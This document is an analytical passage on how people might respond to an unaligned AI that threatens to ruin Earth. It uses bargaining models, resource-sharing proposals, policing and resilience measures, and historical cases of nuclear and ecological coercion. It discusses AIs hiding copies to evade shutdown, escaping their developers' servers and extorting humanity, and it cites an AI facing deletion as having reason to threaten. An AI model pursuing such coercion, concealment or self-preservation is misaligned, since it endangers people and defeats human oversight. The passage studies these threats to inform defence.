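The AI in these examples is hard to deter because it risks only 1 unit. The human side could change that by agreeing to give it a larger share before it makes any threat. If the AI would lose its stake $s$ by carrying out a threat, and a successful threat would bring its total to 50, then by the earlier formula the threat is worth making only when the chance of a concession is above $s/50$.

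| AI's stake | Human side keeps | Threat pays if the chance of concession exceeds | The same, if the AI's utility is the square root of its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 2% | 14% |
| 5 | 95 | 10% | 32% |
| 10 | 90 | 20% | 45% |
| 20 | 80 | 40% | 63% |
| 40 | 60 | 80% | 89% |

If the human side raises the stake from 1 to 20, it gives up 19 units but only has to convince the AI that it would refuse 60% of the time, instead of 98%. That might be realistic for a group of frightened governments.

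Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how likely the human side is to give in to a threat. If the chance is below 2%, the AI has no reason to make a threat, and the human side gives away 19 units for nothing. If the chance is 30%, an AI with 1 unit will threaten Earth, and the human side will end up with an average of 15 units and a 70% chance of ruin. Giving the AI a stake of 20 units would prevent the threat and leave the human side with 80. If the human side is almost certain to give in, it has to offer nearly 50 units, as much as the threat would have won. So sharing is most useful when the human side would probably refuse but can't prove it.

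The last column shows that an easily satisfied AI takes a much smaller stake to deter. A stake of 5 gives more protection against an AI with square-root utility than a stake of 10 does against an AI that values every unit equally.

All of this depends on the AI losing its stake if it ruins Earth. Suppose 19 of its 20 units are in space and out of anyone's reach. The AI then loses only 1 unit if it carries out the threat. It also has more to fall back on if talks fail, so Nash's bargaining solution gives it 59.5 units instead of 50. Making the threat benefits the AI on average when the chance of a concession is above about 2.5%, so the 19 units provide almost no protection.

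Sharing could also encourage threats if the human side gives more to AIs that are better able to ruin Earth, because that rewards them for building weapons. The human side can check a proposed share by asking whether it would offer the same share to an AI that owned just as much but couldn't hurt anyone. If it wouldn't, the AI is getting the share in return for not carrying out a threat, even if nobody has made one. A rule that gave 20 units to every unaligned AI would also leave nothing for humans after the fifth, and an AI that can copy itself could easily make five copies to claim shares.

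### Making a settlement last

An AI also has to believe that people won't take its share back. If it thinks there is a 50% chance they will, a stake of 20 is worth only 10 to it, and a threat becomes worthwhile at a 20% chance of a concession instead of 40%.

The legal scholars Salib and Goldstein (2026) address a related problem in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that current law probably traps humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer peace to conflict. They propose giving AIs some of the basic private-law rights that corporations have, including the rights to own property, make contracts and bring lawsuits.

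They consider giving AIs rights to decent treatment instead, but argue in a commentary published by LawAI that such rights would be neither credible nor robust. Humans have no reliable way to promise to respect them, particularly as AI systems become more capable. Even if humans could make that promise reliably, the rights would resolve only some versions of the dilemma.

Salib and Goldstein are mainly concerned with war, in which each side attacks because it fears the other. Their proposal could also help against extortion, because an AI whose property depends on human courts and customers would lose that property if Earth were destroyed. But property rights would also let the AI build up wealth, which it could move somewhere safe or spend on reducing its dependence on people. A legislature could also repeal the rights, so the AI might doubt that they would last.

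In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill suggest that groups with very different values could each get nearly everything they want through trade. For example, most people might want a pleasant society in the Milky Way, while a minority wants to use all the other galaxies for something else. Easily satisfied groups could get nearly all they want from even a small part of the universe, and everyone else would lose very little.

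An unaligned AI that doesn't care where its resources are could make a similar deal. The human side would keep Earth and everything near it, and the AI would get distant galaxies that few people would miss. If the human side's utility is its share raised to the power of one tenth, giving up 19 of its 99 units lowers that utility by only about 2%. But the AI might keep distant galaxies even after ruining Earth, unless someone could stop it from reaching them, so the share that humans would find easiest to give may deter it least.

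Moorhouse and MacAskill are less hopeful about threats. They warn that carrying out even a small number of threats could destroy much of the future's value, especially if bad outcomes count for more than good ones or are easier to produce. People with good values might also be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to people who make them. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that preventing such threats is worth considerable sacrifice, but say they haven't studied the problem in depth. They think superintelligent AI could make unbreakable contracts possible, but they aren't sure that all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that it would last.

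*AI 2027*, a scenario meant as a prediction and not a recommendation, includes a fictional version of such a system. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) recounts the "slowdown" ending, one of the scenario's two, in which the leading American company discovers that its best system, Agent-4, is misaligned and shuts it down without a settlement. Later, an aligned American system reaches a settlement with a misaligned Chinese one. They design a new AI, Consensus-1, that puts enforcing their treaty ahead of any later orders or attempts to retrain it.

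In the 2026 scenario, competition is closer, with two rivals only a month behind the leading company. In a comment on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a reader describes Consensus-1 limiting one AI to 25% of the resources in space and another to 50%. People and companies divide the rest, and robotic police deal with anyone who takes more.

An enforcer like Consensus-1 would address the main weaknesses of sharing, though these stories aren't evidence that real AIs would reach such an agreement. It could stop people from taking back the AI's stake and stop the AI from keeping the stake after an attack, if the enforcer could survive the ruin of Earth. Much would depend on who designed it, since two unaligned AIs could build an enforcer that faithfully upheld a treaty giving humans nothing.

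An unaligned AI would also need a reason to sign a treaty that bans threats. If it expects a threat against Earth to have a 40% chance of winning it 50 units, and otherwise to win nothing, the threat is worth 20 units to it. It won't accept a treaty that gives it less than that unless the human side first convinces it that the threat is less likely to work.

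## The view that Earth must be defended before it can be threatened

Refusing, redirecting and sharing all deal with an AI that can already damage Earth. Some researchers think the defence should start earlier. They want the human side to stop unaligned AI from gaining that ability, or to make Earth and its people harder to hurt.

Christiano noted that a majority can often stop a minority instead of copying it. If the human side controls 99% of the world's resources, it can inspect laboratories, track computer chips and shut down any AI system that tries to get a dangerous weapon. In the 100-unit example, the human side loses 49.5 units when an AI threatens to leave it with nothing. If the AI would make that threat as soon as it could, policing that lowers its chance of gaining the ability by one percentage point saves the human side about half a unit on average.

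### Finding an AI that hides

People can police only what they know about, so a small unaligned AI would benefit from hiding until it was ready. In *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?*, a 2026 post in his newsletter, David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, describes how a search for one could fail.

About a year earlier, he had joined well-known AI thinkers and former senior government officials in Washington, D.C., for a scenario exercise based on *AI 2027*. An AI openly went rogue, which gave the players as clear a warning as they could have hoped for. They agreed on an international shutdown and unplugged all the servers, but this took a few months. By then, a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. Most of the players concluded that they had lost, because it could probably rebuild its power by hacking, by manipulating people or in some way they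 hadn't thought of.

The exercise is weak evidence about how likely this is, since the players decided who had won based on their own beliefs about superintelligent AI. But real governments could repeat the players' mistake of unplugging everything, which also switched off the AI systems that might have helped against the one in hiding.

Detection can be slow in practice too. In July 2026, AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, and OpenAI took about a week to work out that its own agents were responsible. In online comments, Krueger argued that OpenAI should have to show with very high confidence that no copy of the model had left its servers, even if an escape seemed unlikely. He asked whether anyone could have tampered with the logs, and noted that the company was relying heavily on AI for its investigation. He wrote that once a rogue AI is loose, people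 can't stop it from improving itself or taking over unless they find or contain every copy.

In a commentary for Fortune, Krueger (2026) called for a global halt to advanced AI development, enforced through control of chips. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments could track these chips far more easily than software. *Inkhaven a menu*, his list of planned newsletter posts, also argues for a complete stop because milder rules would be harder to enforce. Vermeer, who led RAND's study of extinction, rejected a shutdown in Scientific American.

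### Why defenders may be slower

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) made an early case against relying on good AI systems. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can do.) He argued that attack is often easier than defence, and that people might not trust their own AI systems enough to let them defend effectively. He doubted that cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would make up for these disadvantages.

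The options he thought might work were drastic. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, hand the defence to friendly systems that they could no longer correct, or build an enormous defence system after a first catastrophe. He didn't think any of these was likely to happen. Nobody could stop the friendly systems if they made a mistake, which is also the problem with an AI that refuses every order to pay an extortionist.

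Barten and Martin (2025) argue in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* that the law also delays defenders. A defensive AI and its owners have to obey the law, but an unaligned AI can steal money, break into servers and hire people with the proceeds. A security company's AI could do little outside its clients' computers. A police AI could act only within its country, and only after somebody had broken a law. An army's AI could act abroad, but at the risk of starting a war. Defenders do have some advantages, such as legal access to money, public credibility and help from the authorities.

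Barten and Martin also warn that several layers of defence can fail together. If an attack has to get past four independent defences that each stop 80% of attempts, about one attempt in 600 succeeds. If the AI finds a route that meets just one of those defences, one attempt in five succeeds. Their example of such a route is extortion by an escaped AI that gains control of a weapon of mass destruction, fires it once and threatens to fire again unless people obey.

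They judge that biology strongly favours attackers at present and that computer security moderately favours them, while the balance in physical defence depends on the circumstances. They call these ratings speculative, and AI helped write about half of the post, so the ratings are a rough guide at best. Past wars aren't a much better guide, because the winners usually wanted to live on the land afterwards, which kept them from using methods that an AI with no need for air or soil could consider.

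Policing can even make a threat more likely. An AI that expects people to find and delete it anyway has nothing to lose, so a threat would be worthwhile even if the chance of a concession were below the usual 2%. Barten and Martin quote a similar point from the philosopher Toby Ord, that a model which knows its makers will soon replace it may have to act as soon as it has any chance of winning. The human side could reduce this danger by promising to spare, or even reward, an AI that gave itself up, but the AI would have to believe the promise.

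Finally, a system able to find every hidden AI would give its operators great power over people. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a similar trade-off in his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*. He thinks the best futures would require constraining ruthless competitors a good deal, but worries about how much top-down control that might take.

### Armour for the sheep

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves". He argues that hunting down every threat requires one dominant power, and that a powerful AI could take over that power's defences and use them to attack. Armour would make the world less vulnerable to any attacker.

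Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that armour is better where people have a choice. But he says they often don't, which is why societies hunt down murderers instead of giving everyone body armour. He thinks the most powerful AI systems at any time have to be aligned, though weaker ones may not need to be.

They also disagree about timing. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI could cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest could put sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings by then. Kokotajlo fears that a defender six months behind would lose. The researcher Tom Davidson replies that a six-month lag matters less if an attacker needs years to build physical infrastructure.

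A deeper worry is that unaligned AI systems might design the defences. Kokotajlo suggests that these systems could work hard on many defensive projects and neglect only those that would stop them, and that few people would find this suspicious. Davidson proposes asking human experts to list the 50 best projects and checking whether the AI had missed any good ones. This check would be easier if the human side also had aligned systems, as Christiano's argument assumes it does. People would still have to pay for the defences before they needed them, and Yudkowsky points out that even Covid-19 didn't lead to massive investment in fast defences.

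### What each unit of protection returns

Protective measures raise $h$, the amount the human side would still have if the AI carried out its threat. Under Nash's bargaining solution, each unit these measures save gains the human side half a unit in the bargain. If the AI ruins Earth anyway, the human side keeps the whole unit. The same measures also help in a war or an accident.

People who fear losing everything gain much more from the first few units:

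| Human side keeps if talks fail | Its agreed share if utility equals share | Its agreed share if utility is the square root of its share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.5 | 33 |
| 1 | 50 | 37.1 |
| 4 | 51.5 | 41.6 |
| 25 | 62 | 58.5 |
| 90 | 94.5 | 94.5 |

In the last column, saving one unit recovers about four, because people with something to fall back on are less desperate for a deal. This works only if the people bargaining care about what has been saved, so a bunker full of strangers may not make a frightened government much more willing to refuse a deal.

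The AI can also choose its threat after seeing the defences. Suppose a plague would leave the human side with 10 units and failed harvests would leave it with 30. If better masks raise the first figure to 70, the AI will threaten the harvests instead. The human side's fallback then rises by 20 units instead of 60, so it gains 10 units in the bargain instead of 30. Spreading money over several weak points is therefore better than perfecting one defence.

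### Masks, food, shelters and seeds

*Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026) puts preventing extinction ahead of other resilience work, because that work is meaningless if humanity dies out. Some protective measures serve both purposes. The costs below are approximate and cover different things, so they show only the scale of each measure.

| Measure | What it protects | Progress by 2026 | Rough cost | What it leaves exposed |
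|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease surveillance and protective equipment | People during a plague | Many countries test wastewater, mostly for known diseases; stocks of good masks are patchy | $30 for a reusable respirator | Crops, wildlife and people infected before anyone notices |
| Resilient food | People after failed harvests | Grain stocks would last about four months; a few small factories make protein without farmland | $450 billion for a year's emergency grain | Farmland, wild species and people whom supplies can't reach |
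| Refuges | The people inside | Switzerland has shelter places for its whole population, for short stays | A few thousand dollars a place for a basic shelter | Everyone outside, and the world people return to |
| Seed and gene banks | Crop varieties and some wild species | The Svalbard vault in Norway holds over 1.3 million seed samples | About $9 million to build the vault | Most animals, soils and working ecosystems |
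| Settlements off Earth | The settlers | Crews live on space stations but rely on supplies from Earth | About $3 billion a year for NASA's part of the International Space Station | Nearly everyone, and all life on Earth |
| Storing humans | People whom others can later revive | Companies have frozen several hundred people after death and revived none | About $30,000 to over $200,000 a person | The storage sites, and everything on Earth outside them |

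Respirators are probably the best bargain. At $30 each, enough for 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion, and those workers could keep food, water and power going while others stayed at home. Disease surveillance is useful because people need to know when to wear the respirators. A test for known diseases may miss an engineered one, so some researchers sequence all the genetic material in a sample and look for anything unfamiliar.

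The food estimate assumes that 8.2 billion people each eat about 0.6 kg of grain a day, which comes to 1.8 billion tonnes a year at roughly $250 a tonne, excluding storage. That is more than half of a normal year's cereal harvest, so governments would have to build the stock gradually or prices would rise sharply. A year's supply would weaken the threat only if farming could recover within that year or other food sources could replace it.

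Refuges create a political problem if leaders have shelters and most citizens don't, because the leaders may then refuse demands that the citizens would want them to accept. Universal shelters avoid this problem, but Switzerland's are meant for stays of days or weeks, after which people would need a habitable country to return to.

Seed banks have already proved useful. In 2015, researchers who had lost access to their collection in Aleppo during the Syrian war withdrew seeds they had stored in Svalbard and used them to rebuild it. They could do this because they had fields to plant. A seed bank saves genetic information, but people need soil, water and a suitable climate to turn that into food or forests.

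### Biosphere 2 and closed habitats

A refuge for the survivors of a ruined Earth, or a settlement on another planet, would have to produce its own air, water and food indefinitely. The most ambitious test so far is Biosphere 2, a sealed glass and steel complex of about 1.3 hectares in Arizona. Its builders filled it with small versions of a rainforest, savanna, desert and ocean, along with a farm. In September 1991, eight people moved in for two years.

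Within 16 months, oxygen had fallen from about 21% of the air to about 14%, and the managers had to pump in more. Microbes in the rich soil were using oxygen faster than the plants could replace it. The microbes gave off carbon dioxide, but the bare concrete absorbed much of it, which made the cause harder to find.

Joel Cohen and David Tilman reviewed the project in *Science* in 1996 and reported that 19 of the 25 vertebrate species had died out, along with every pollinating insect. Ants and cockroaches thrived. Cohen and Tilman concluded that nobody yet knew how to build a system that would give people what natural ecosystems provide for free.

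Biosphere 2 cost roughly $200 million, or $25 million for each resident. At that price, a habitat for 10,000 people would cost $250 billion, though a larger one might be cheaper per person. Biosphere 2 also got its electricity from outside, which survivors might not be able to do.

Simpler habitats have done better. In 2017 and 2018, volunteers in Beijing took turns living, four at a time, in a sealed laboratory called Lunar Palace 1 for a total of 370 days. The designers reported that it recycled about 98% of the materials its occupants needed. It had crops, edible insects and machines to clean the air and water, but no rainforest like the one in Biosphere 2. Running for a year with outside power and engineers nearby is still far from supporting people for several generations without help. The comparison also suggests that the easiest way to keep people alive in a closed habitat is to leave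 out most of nature.

### Storing humans for later

Christiano's last resort was for aligned AI systems to put some humans in cold storage and revive them when the danger had passed. He thought this would work but that most people would be very unhappy if it became necessary. He was almost certain it wouldn't. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes the idea as uploading people's minds to a computer and calls it "dodgy". Uploading would need a different technology from revival after cold storage, and neither exists.

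Storage is meant to preserve the people aligned AI takes its instructions from, so it has to preserve an adult's memories and character. So far, the only form of human life that doctors can store and revive is the frozen embryo, which can't tell an AI what anyone alive today wanted. A baby born in 2025 had spent about 30 years as a frozen embryo.

Even a perfect storage method would help in the bargain only as far as people trusted it. If they thought they had a 50% chance of waking up, storage would preserve about half the value they placed on their own survival. The sleepers would also depend on the AI systems guarding them and couldn't notice if those systems stopped serving them. The systems could get instructions from a small group kept awake in a refuge, but those few people would then be making decisions for everyone else.

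### Saving people without saving nature

Even if all of these measures saved every human, the AI could still threaten other life on Earth. Many people value forests, reefs and wild animals for their own sake. In 1973, the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last person on Earth destroying every other living thing before dying. Many people who hear the example think the destruction would be wrong, even though no human would be left to miss what was lost. Someone who agrees has a reason to make concessions to protect other living things even when no human is in danger.

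Carlsmith distinguishes the values that direct work from the things those values are about. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the parents' values direct the guard's work, and the children are what the parents value. Refuges and cold storage protect the people whose values direct human-aligned AI. But for those who love the living world, this leaves what they value unprotected, as if the guard had taken the parents to safety and left the children behind.

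Suppose that 30 of the human side's 99 units come from having a living Earth, and that it would keep the other 69 if Earth were ruined. Under Nash's bargaining solution, the human side would give the AI 15 units to leave Earth alone. The AI would end up with 16 units instead of 1 without endangering any human lives.

Gene banks reduce this loss more for some people than for others. In 2020, scientists cloned a black-footed ferret from cells frozen in 1988. They needed a domestic ferret to carry the clone, and if Earth were ruined, there might be no surrogate and no wild habitat left. The philosopher Robert Elliot argued in 1982 that even a perfectly restored landscape lacks some of the original's value, much as a perfect forgery does. Someone who agrees with him would still give something up to save the original, while someone who cares only that ferrets exist might consider a reliable backup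 nearly as good.

These differences could divide the human side. If half of the 99 groups cared about wild nature and half cared only about human survival, the second half could move to safety and refuse to contribute. The AI could then make its demands only of the groups that cared about nature. People who are safe can also refuse more calmly, which should discourage an extortionist. But if the AI carried out its threat anyway, the harm would fall on everything else alive.

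A threat to a reef or a remote forest may also be easier to believe, since carrying it out would hardly endanger the industry an AI needs. People can't evacuate a rainforest or put it in cold storage, so protecting it still depends on stopping the AI before it can do damage.

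## What threats by states and ecological hostage-taking have achieved

No government has yet faced an AI that could ruin Earth, but since 1945 many have faced one of the few states with enough nuclear weapons to destroy almost any opponent. If the power to do immense harm wins concessions, those states should have got their way more often than others. Owners of oil fields and forests, who have asked for something in return for leaving them intact, provide another comparison.

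### Two hundred demands backed by force

Political scientists call a threat compellent if it is meant to make the target change something, for instance by giving up land, and deterrent if it is meant only to keep the target from acting. An AI that demands half the world's resources is making a compellent threat, while one that warns people not to touch its data centres is making a deterrent one.

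In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Sechser and Fuhrmann argued that nuclear weapons are very poor tools for compelling anyone. Their later book chapter *Standoffs* (2017) uses Sechser's dataset of 210 occasions between 1918 and 2001 when states demanded a change and threatened force. Several states sometimes made a demand together, so there are 242 pairs of threatener and target. The threatener had nuclear weapons in 49 of them.

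Sechser and Fuhrmann counted a threat as successful only if the target voluntarily met every demand and the threatener used no military force. By this standard the American ultimatum to Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War failed, because Iraq ignored it and the United States had to fight.

Threats by nuclear states succeeded 20% of the time, and threats by other states 32%. When only the threatener had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16%, compared with 33% in all other cases. After Sechser and Fuhrmann adjusted for conventional military strength, the stakes and other differences, nuclear states still did worse, at 29% against 41%, but that gap could easily be chance. So nuclear weapons made no detectable difference, and the results don't show that they are a handicap. This result held when they also counted threats that succeeded after limited fighting, as long as the target suffered fewer than 100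 deaths.

They give three reasons. A nuclear weapon can destroy a city but can't capture it, so it is little use for seizing what the threatening state wants. Using it would bring sanctions, isolation and new enemies. And a state making a compellent demand is usually asking for something it has already managed without, so it rarely has enough at stake to accept those consequences.

North Korea ignored American threats after it seized the spy ship *Pueblo* in 1968, and Iran did the same when it held American embassy staff hostage in 1979. Neither country had nuclear weapons or would have given up much by complying. They probably refused because they didn't expect the United States to use nuclear weapons over a ship or hostages.

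### Why other studies found an advantage

Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Winning with the Bomb*, examined international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that nuclear states were more likely to prevail against opponents without nuclear weapons, and that these crises tended to be shorter. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, studied 20 crises between nuclear states and found that the side with more weapons won more often. He argues that this side expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it is willing to run a greater risk of one.

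The studies disagree partly because they count different things. Beardsley, Asal and Kroenig all used a dataset of crises in which, according to *Standoffs*, about 85% of the entries contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, Belgian paratroopers used American planes to rescue hostages in the Congo. The dataset records a victory for the United States and a defeat for the Soviet Union, which had denounced the rescue, though neither had demanded anything of the other.

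Many of the other victories were successes for deterrence. Sechser and Fuhrmann point to the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, which counts as an American win because China didn't attack Taiwan. They also note that the side with more nuclear weapons won only 10 of Kroenig's 20 crises. Higgins et al., in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reanalysed Kroenig's data and found that his result disappeared when they coded and modelled the cases in other reasonable ways.

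Kroenig thinks Sechser's data are flawed. He counted 10 of 29 statistical tests in which nuclear weapons made a threat significantly less likely to succeed, and several in which conventional weakness seemed to help. He called these results bizarre and suspected that the coding favours weak states. But most of the tests show no significant effect either way, which is what Sechser and Fuhrmann claim.

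Researchers only see the crises that happen, which can skew the evidence. *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* argues that a state facing annihilation will give in before a crisis begins, unless giving in would be just as deadly. The weak states that do end up in crises are therefore unusually determined. This would explain the article's finding that the state with more weapons tends to win when the two arsenals are similar in size, but has no advantage when its arsenal is far larger.

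Sechser and Fuhrmann checked for a related bias, in which nuclear states make only the hardest demands. They found the reverse. Territory or leadership was at stake in 51% of nuclear states' demands, compared with 72% of other states' demands. In a review in H-Diplo | ISSF *Roundtable XI-15*, Beardsley objected that ambitious or endangered states are also more likely to build nuclear weapons. Statistical corrections can't fully remove that objection, because nuclear weapons aren't assigned to states at random.

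### Ten nuclear threats

These studies mostly test what happens when a state that owns nuclear weapons makes a threat of any kind. Some of the researchers assume that the weapons always influence a crisis, even if nobody mentions them. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, reject that assumption. They looked for demands that a state had backed with a nuclear threat, either in words or by a signal such as putting bombers on alert, and found one in only 6 of 50 compellent threats by nuclear states in Sechser's data. Their own search of the period since 1945 produced ten:

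| Threatener and target | Year | Demand | Result, as Downes and Glaser judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Japan | 1945 | Surrender | Succeeded |
| Soviet Union, Britain and France | 1956 | Leave the Suez Canal area | Failed; they left, very likely for other reasons |
| Soviet Union, the Western powers | 1958 and 1961 | Leave West Berlin | Failed both times |
| United States, Soviet Union | 1962 | Remove missiles from Cuba | Succeeded |
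| Soviet Union, China | 1969 (two threats) | Return to border talks | The first failed, the second succeeded |
| United States, Soviet Union and North Vietnam | 1969 | End the Vietnam War | Failed; the signal was too vague |
| United States, Egypt | 1973 | Withdraw a request for US and Soviet troops | Failed; Egypt withdrew it, very likely for other reasons |
| India, Pakistan | 2001–02 | Stop supporting terrorists and hand over 20 suspects | Failed after slight short-term compliance |

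Three successes in ten cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and some of the judgements about what counts as a success are debatable. Sechser's dataset counts the Suez threat as a success because Britain and France did what the Soviet Union demanded. Downes and Glaser count it as a failure because the threat probably wasn't the reason they did so.

A target that stays in an escalating crisis despite knowing the danger has already decided it can stand up to the threatener, so the size of the arsenals doesn't predict the outcome. A target taken by surprise hasn't weighed the danger. When Japan chose to fight on in 1945, it didn't know that the United States had an atomic bomb. An AI that suddenly revealed it could wreck the biosphere would have the same advantage of surprise.

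Some governments may have given in before anyone threatened them, which would leave no crisis to count. Downes and Glaser doubt this, because a concession large enough to matter would be easy to notice and they know of none. Governments would also have good reason to wait, since the threat might never come and they could usually still give in if it did.

### Kuwait's oil wells

States have rarely used ecological damage to make demands, but Iraq did after it invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The United Nations imposed an embargo, and in September Iraq's leaders threatened to destroy the region's oil fields if the embargo began to strangle their country. Iraqi troops wired Kuwait's wells with explosives. That autumn King Hussein of Jordan warned that burning the wells would be an environmental disaster, and some scientists feared that the smoke could disrupt the climate far beyond the Gulf.

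In January 1991, President George H. W. Bush responded with a threat of his own, writing to Saddam Hussein that Iraq would "pay a terrible price" if it destroyed the oil fields. Iraq's foreign minister read the letter but declined to take it with him.

Neither threat worked. The coalition kept the embargo and began bombing on 17 January. Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 wells, most of them in late February as they were losing Kuwait. Firefighters put out the last fire on 6 November. The smoke did great damage in the region but stayed too low to change the world's climate. The United Nations later made Iraq pay $52.4 billion in compensation for the war, about a tenth of it for environmental damage.

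Iraq's threat to burn Kuwait's oil wells was extortion to the extent that it was meant to get the embargo lifted or prevent an attack. The fires are harder to classify. By late February they couldn't win Iraq any concession, but they could hide its troops from aircraft and deprive Kuwait of its oil. If those were the reasons, burning the wells was an act of war that Iraq might have committed without making a demand. The case is therefore not evidence that an extortionist would carry out its threat on principle, but it does show that a firm refusal doesn't guarantee safety and that a threat of retaliation can fail against an army that is about to lose the territory anyway.

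### Ecuador's offer

In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave about 850 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park, an exceptionally biodiverse part of the Amazon. In return, he asked other countries for $3.6 billion, roughly half of what Ecuador expected to earn from the oil. Contributors would receive certificates that Ecuador promised to repay if it ever drilled.

By August 2013 the fund had received about $13 million, less than half a percent of the target. Correa cancelled the plan, saying the world had failed Ecuador. Production began in 2016. About 59% of voters chose to stop it in a referendum in August 2023, and the government closed the first well a year later.

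Critics called it blackmail when Ecuador offered not to drill for oil in exchange for payment. But Ecuador had a good reason to drill even without the prospect of being paid to stop, so the offer was a trade. It would have been extortion only if Ecuador had planned to drill just to get paid for stopping.

Germany declined to pay partly because its development minister worried about setting a precedent. Other countries may have doubted that a later government would keep the promise. Each country could also hope that others would pay, since it would benefit from the forest whether or not it contributed.

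### Why a buyer waits and an owner cuts

The economist Harstad (2016), in *The market for conservation and other hostages*, gives a more general explanation. Someone owns a forest and is tempted to cut it down, while a buyer would gain more from keeping it. Plenty of prices would leave both of them better off, and yet they can't settle into a reliable trade:

1. If the owner expects the buyer to pay soon, it leaves the forest standing, because the price is worth more than the timber.
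2. If the buyer expects the forest to stay standing, it puts off paying.
3. If the owner expects never to be paid, it cuts the forest.
4. If the buyer expects the owner to cut, it would rather pay at once, which leads back to the first step.

Neither certain payment nor certain cutting can last. In equilibrium, both sides act unpredictably, and the owner cuts with some probability in each period.

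A simplified version with invented numbers shows where the probabilities come from. Let $g$ be what the owner gains by cutting, $w$ what the buyer loses if that happens, and $m$ the price. Waiting a year multiplies the value of anything by $\delta$, here 0.95. Each year the buyer pays with probability $y$. If it doesn't, the owner cuts with probability $z$. Each side is willing to be unpredictable only if both of its options are worth the same to it, so

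$$g = \delta\,[\,ym + (1-y)g\,], \qquad m = zw + (1-z)\,\delta m.$$

In the first equation, cutting now is worth as much to the owner as waiting a year. In the second, paying now costs the buyer as much, on average, as waiting. The price in the table is always halfway between what the forest is worth to the owner and what it is worth to the buyer.

| Owner gains by cutting | Buyer loses | Price | Buyer pays each year | Owner cuts if unpaid | Forest survives |
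|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 5.3% | 9.1% | 38% |
| 10 | 90 | 50 | 1.3% | 5.9% | 18% |
| 1 | 30 | 15.5 | 0.4% | 5.1% | 7% |

The second row shows Harstad's surprising result that conservation is less likely when it is more valuable. A more valuable forest commands a higher price, and a small chance of a high price is enough to keep the owner waiting, so the buyer pays less often. He also finds that if the owner sets the price and both sides are patient, the forest is certain to disappear eventually. More potential buyers also make cutting more likely, which would be a disadvantage for a human side divided into 99 groups.

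The third row is closest to the case of a threatener that holds something only the other side values. An owner that gains almost nothing by cutting will wait for even a tiny chance of payment, so the buyer hardly ever pays, and the forest has only a 7% chance of surviving. But if cutting would leave the owner worse off, it would rather wait forever than cut, so the forest is safe and the buyer never needs to pay.

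An AI that would lose by ruining Earth is in this last position, and in the model it has no leverage unless it can commit itself to carrying out the threat. An AI that would gain slightly, perhaps because it could build on the land, is in the third row and is much more dangerous. The human side might be unable to tell the two apart, and it could lose the planet if it treated the second as a bluffing extortionist.

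Some real trades have gone better than the model predicts. In 2008 Norway pledged up to $1 billion to Brazil for reducing deforestation, with payments that depended on results. It stopped paying in 2019 after Brazil's government dismantled the management of the fund that received the money, and resumed in 2023. This was closer to renting the forest's protection than to buying it. Harstad finds that renting has similar flaws, although it can work better than buying when the forest would be expensive for the buyer to protect. For Earth, buying would mean paying the AI once to give up its weapon, and renting would mean paying it every year not to use the weapon. People would probably prefer to buy, if they could check that the AI had no second weapon.

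### What carries over to an AI

Every state that made these threats was run by people who needed a habitable planet and had something to lose from retaliation. Even the Iraqi soldiers who burned Kuwait's wells had a country to return to. An AI that needed neither a biosphere nor others' goodwill would have no close precedent, so these cases are poor evidence about whether it would make a threat or carry one out.

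Sechser and Fuhrmann's reasons for scepticism about nuclear coercion apply poorly to an AI that owns 1% of the world's resources, expects people to delete it and doesn't need breathable air. They allow that nuclear weapons could give leverage to a state that was too weak to get what it wanted by conventional means, had exceptionally high stakes, or would face few consequences for using them. Downes and Glaser quote this passage and point out that such conditions, though rare, have occurred. All three could hold for this AI. If it still relies on human power plants and chip factories, however, using its weapon would do it serious harm, and Sechser and Fuhrmann's argument becomes much stronger.

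The record is better evidence about how targets would respond, because the targets would again be people. People refuse threats more often than the power of the weapons would suggest. But to deter an AI with 1 unit from demanding an even split, they would have to concede less than 2% of the time. Even on Sechser and Fuhrmann's strict definition, targets gave in to nuclear states 20% of the time. Many of those demands were for much less than half of everything, so the rate for an AI's demand could be lower, but it would have to be at least ten times lower for the record to support relying on refusal.

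The size of the demand probably matters a great deal. In 1969, China only had to return to talks. In 1962, the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba, but President Kennedy promised not to invade the island and privately agreed to take American missiles out of Turkey. Japan gave up far more in 1945, but by then it had lost most of its navy and merchant fleet, atomic bombs had destroyed two of its cities, and the Soviet Union was invading Japanese-held Manchuria. Under the thresholds given earlier, an AI that has 1 unit and a 30% chance of winning a concession would gain from demanding a total of 10 units but not from demanding 2.

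*Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can sometimes coerce a nuclear rival by threatening a limited conventional victory, but rarely gets the chance, because it has to win while holding back enough to avoid nuclear war. An AI that threatened one region would likewise have to do enough damage to frighten people without convincing them that they had to destroy the AI whatever the consequences.

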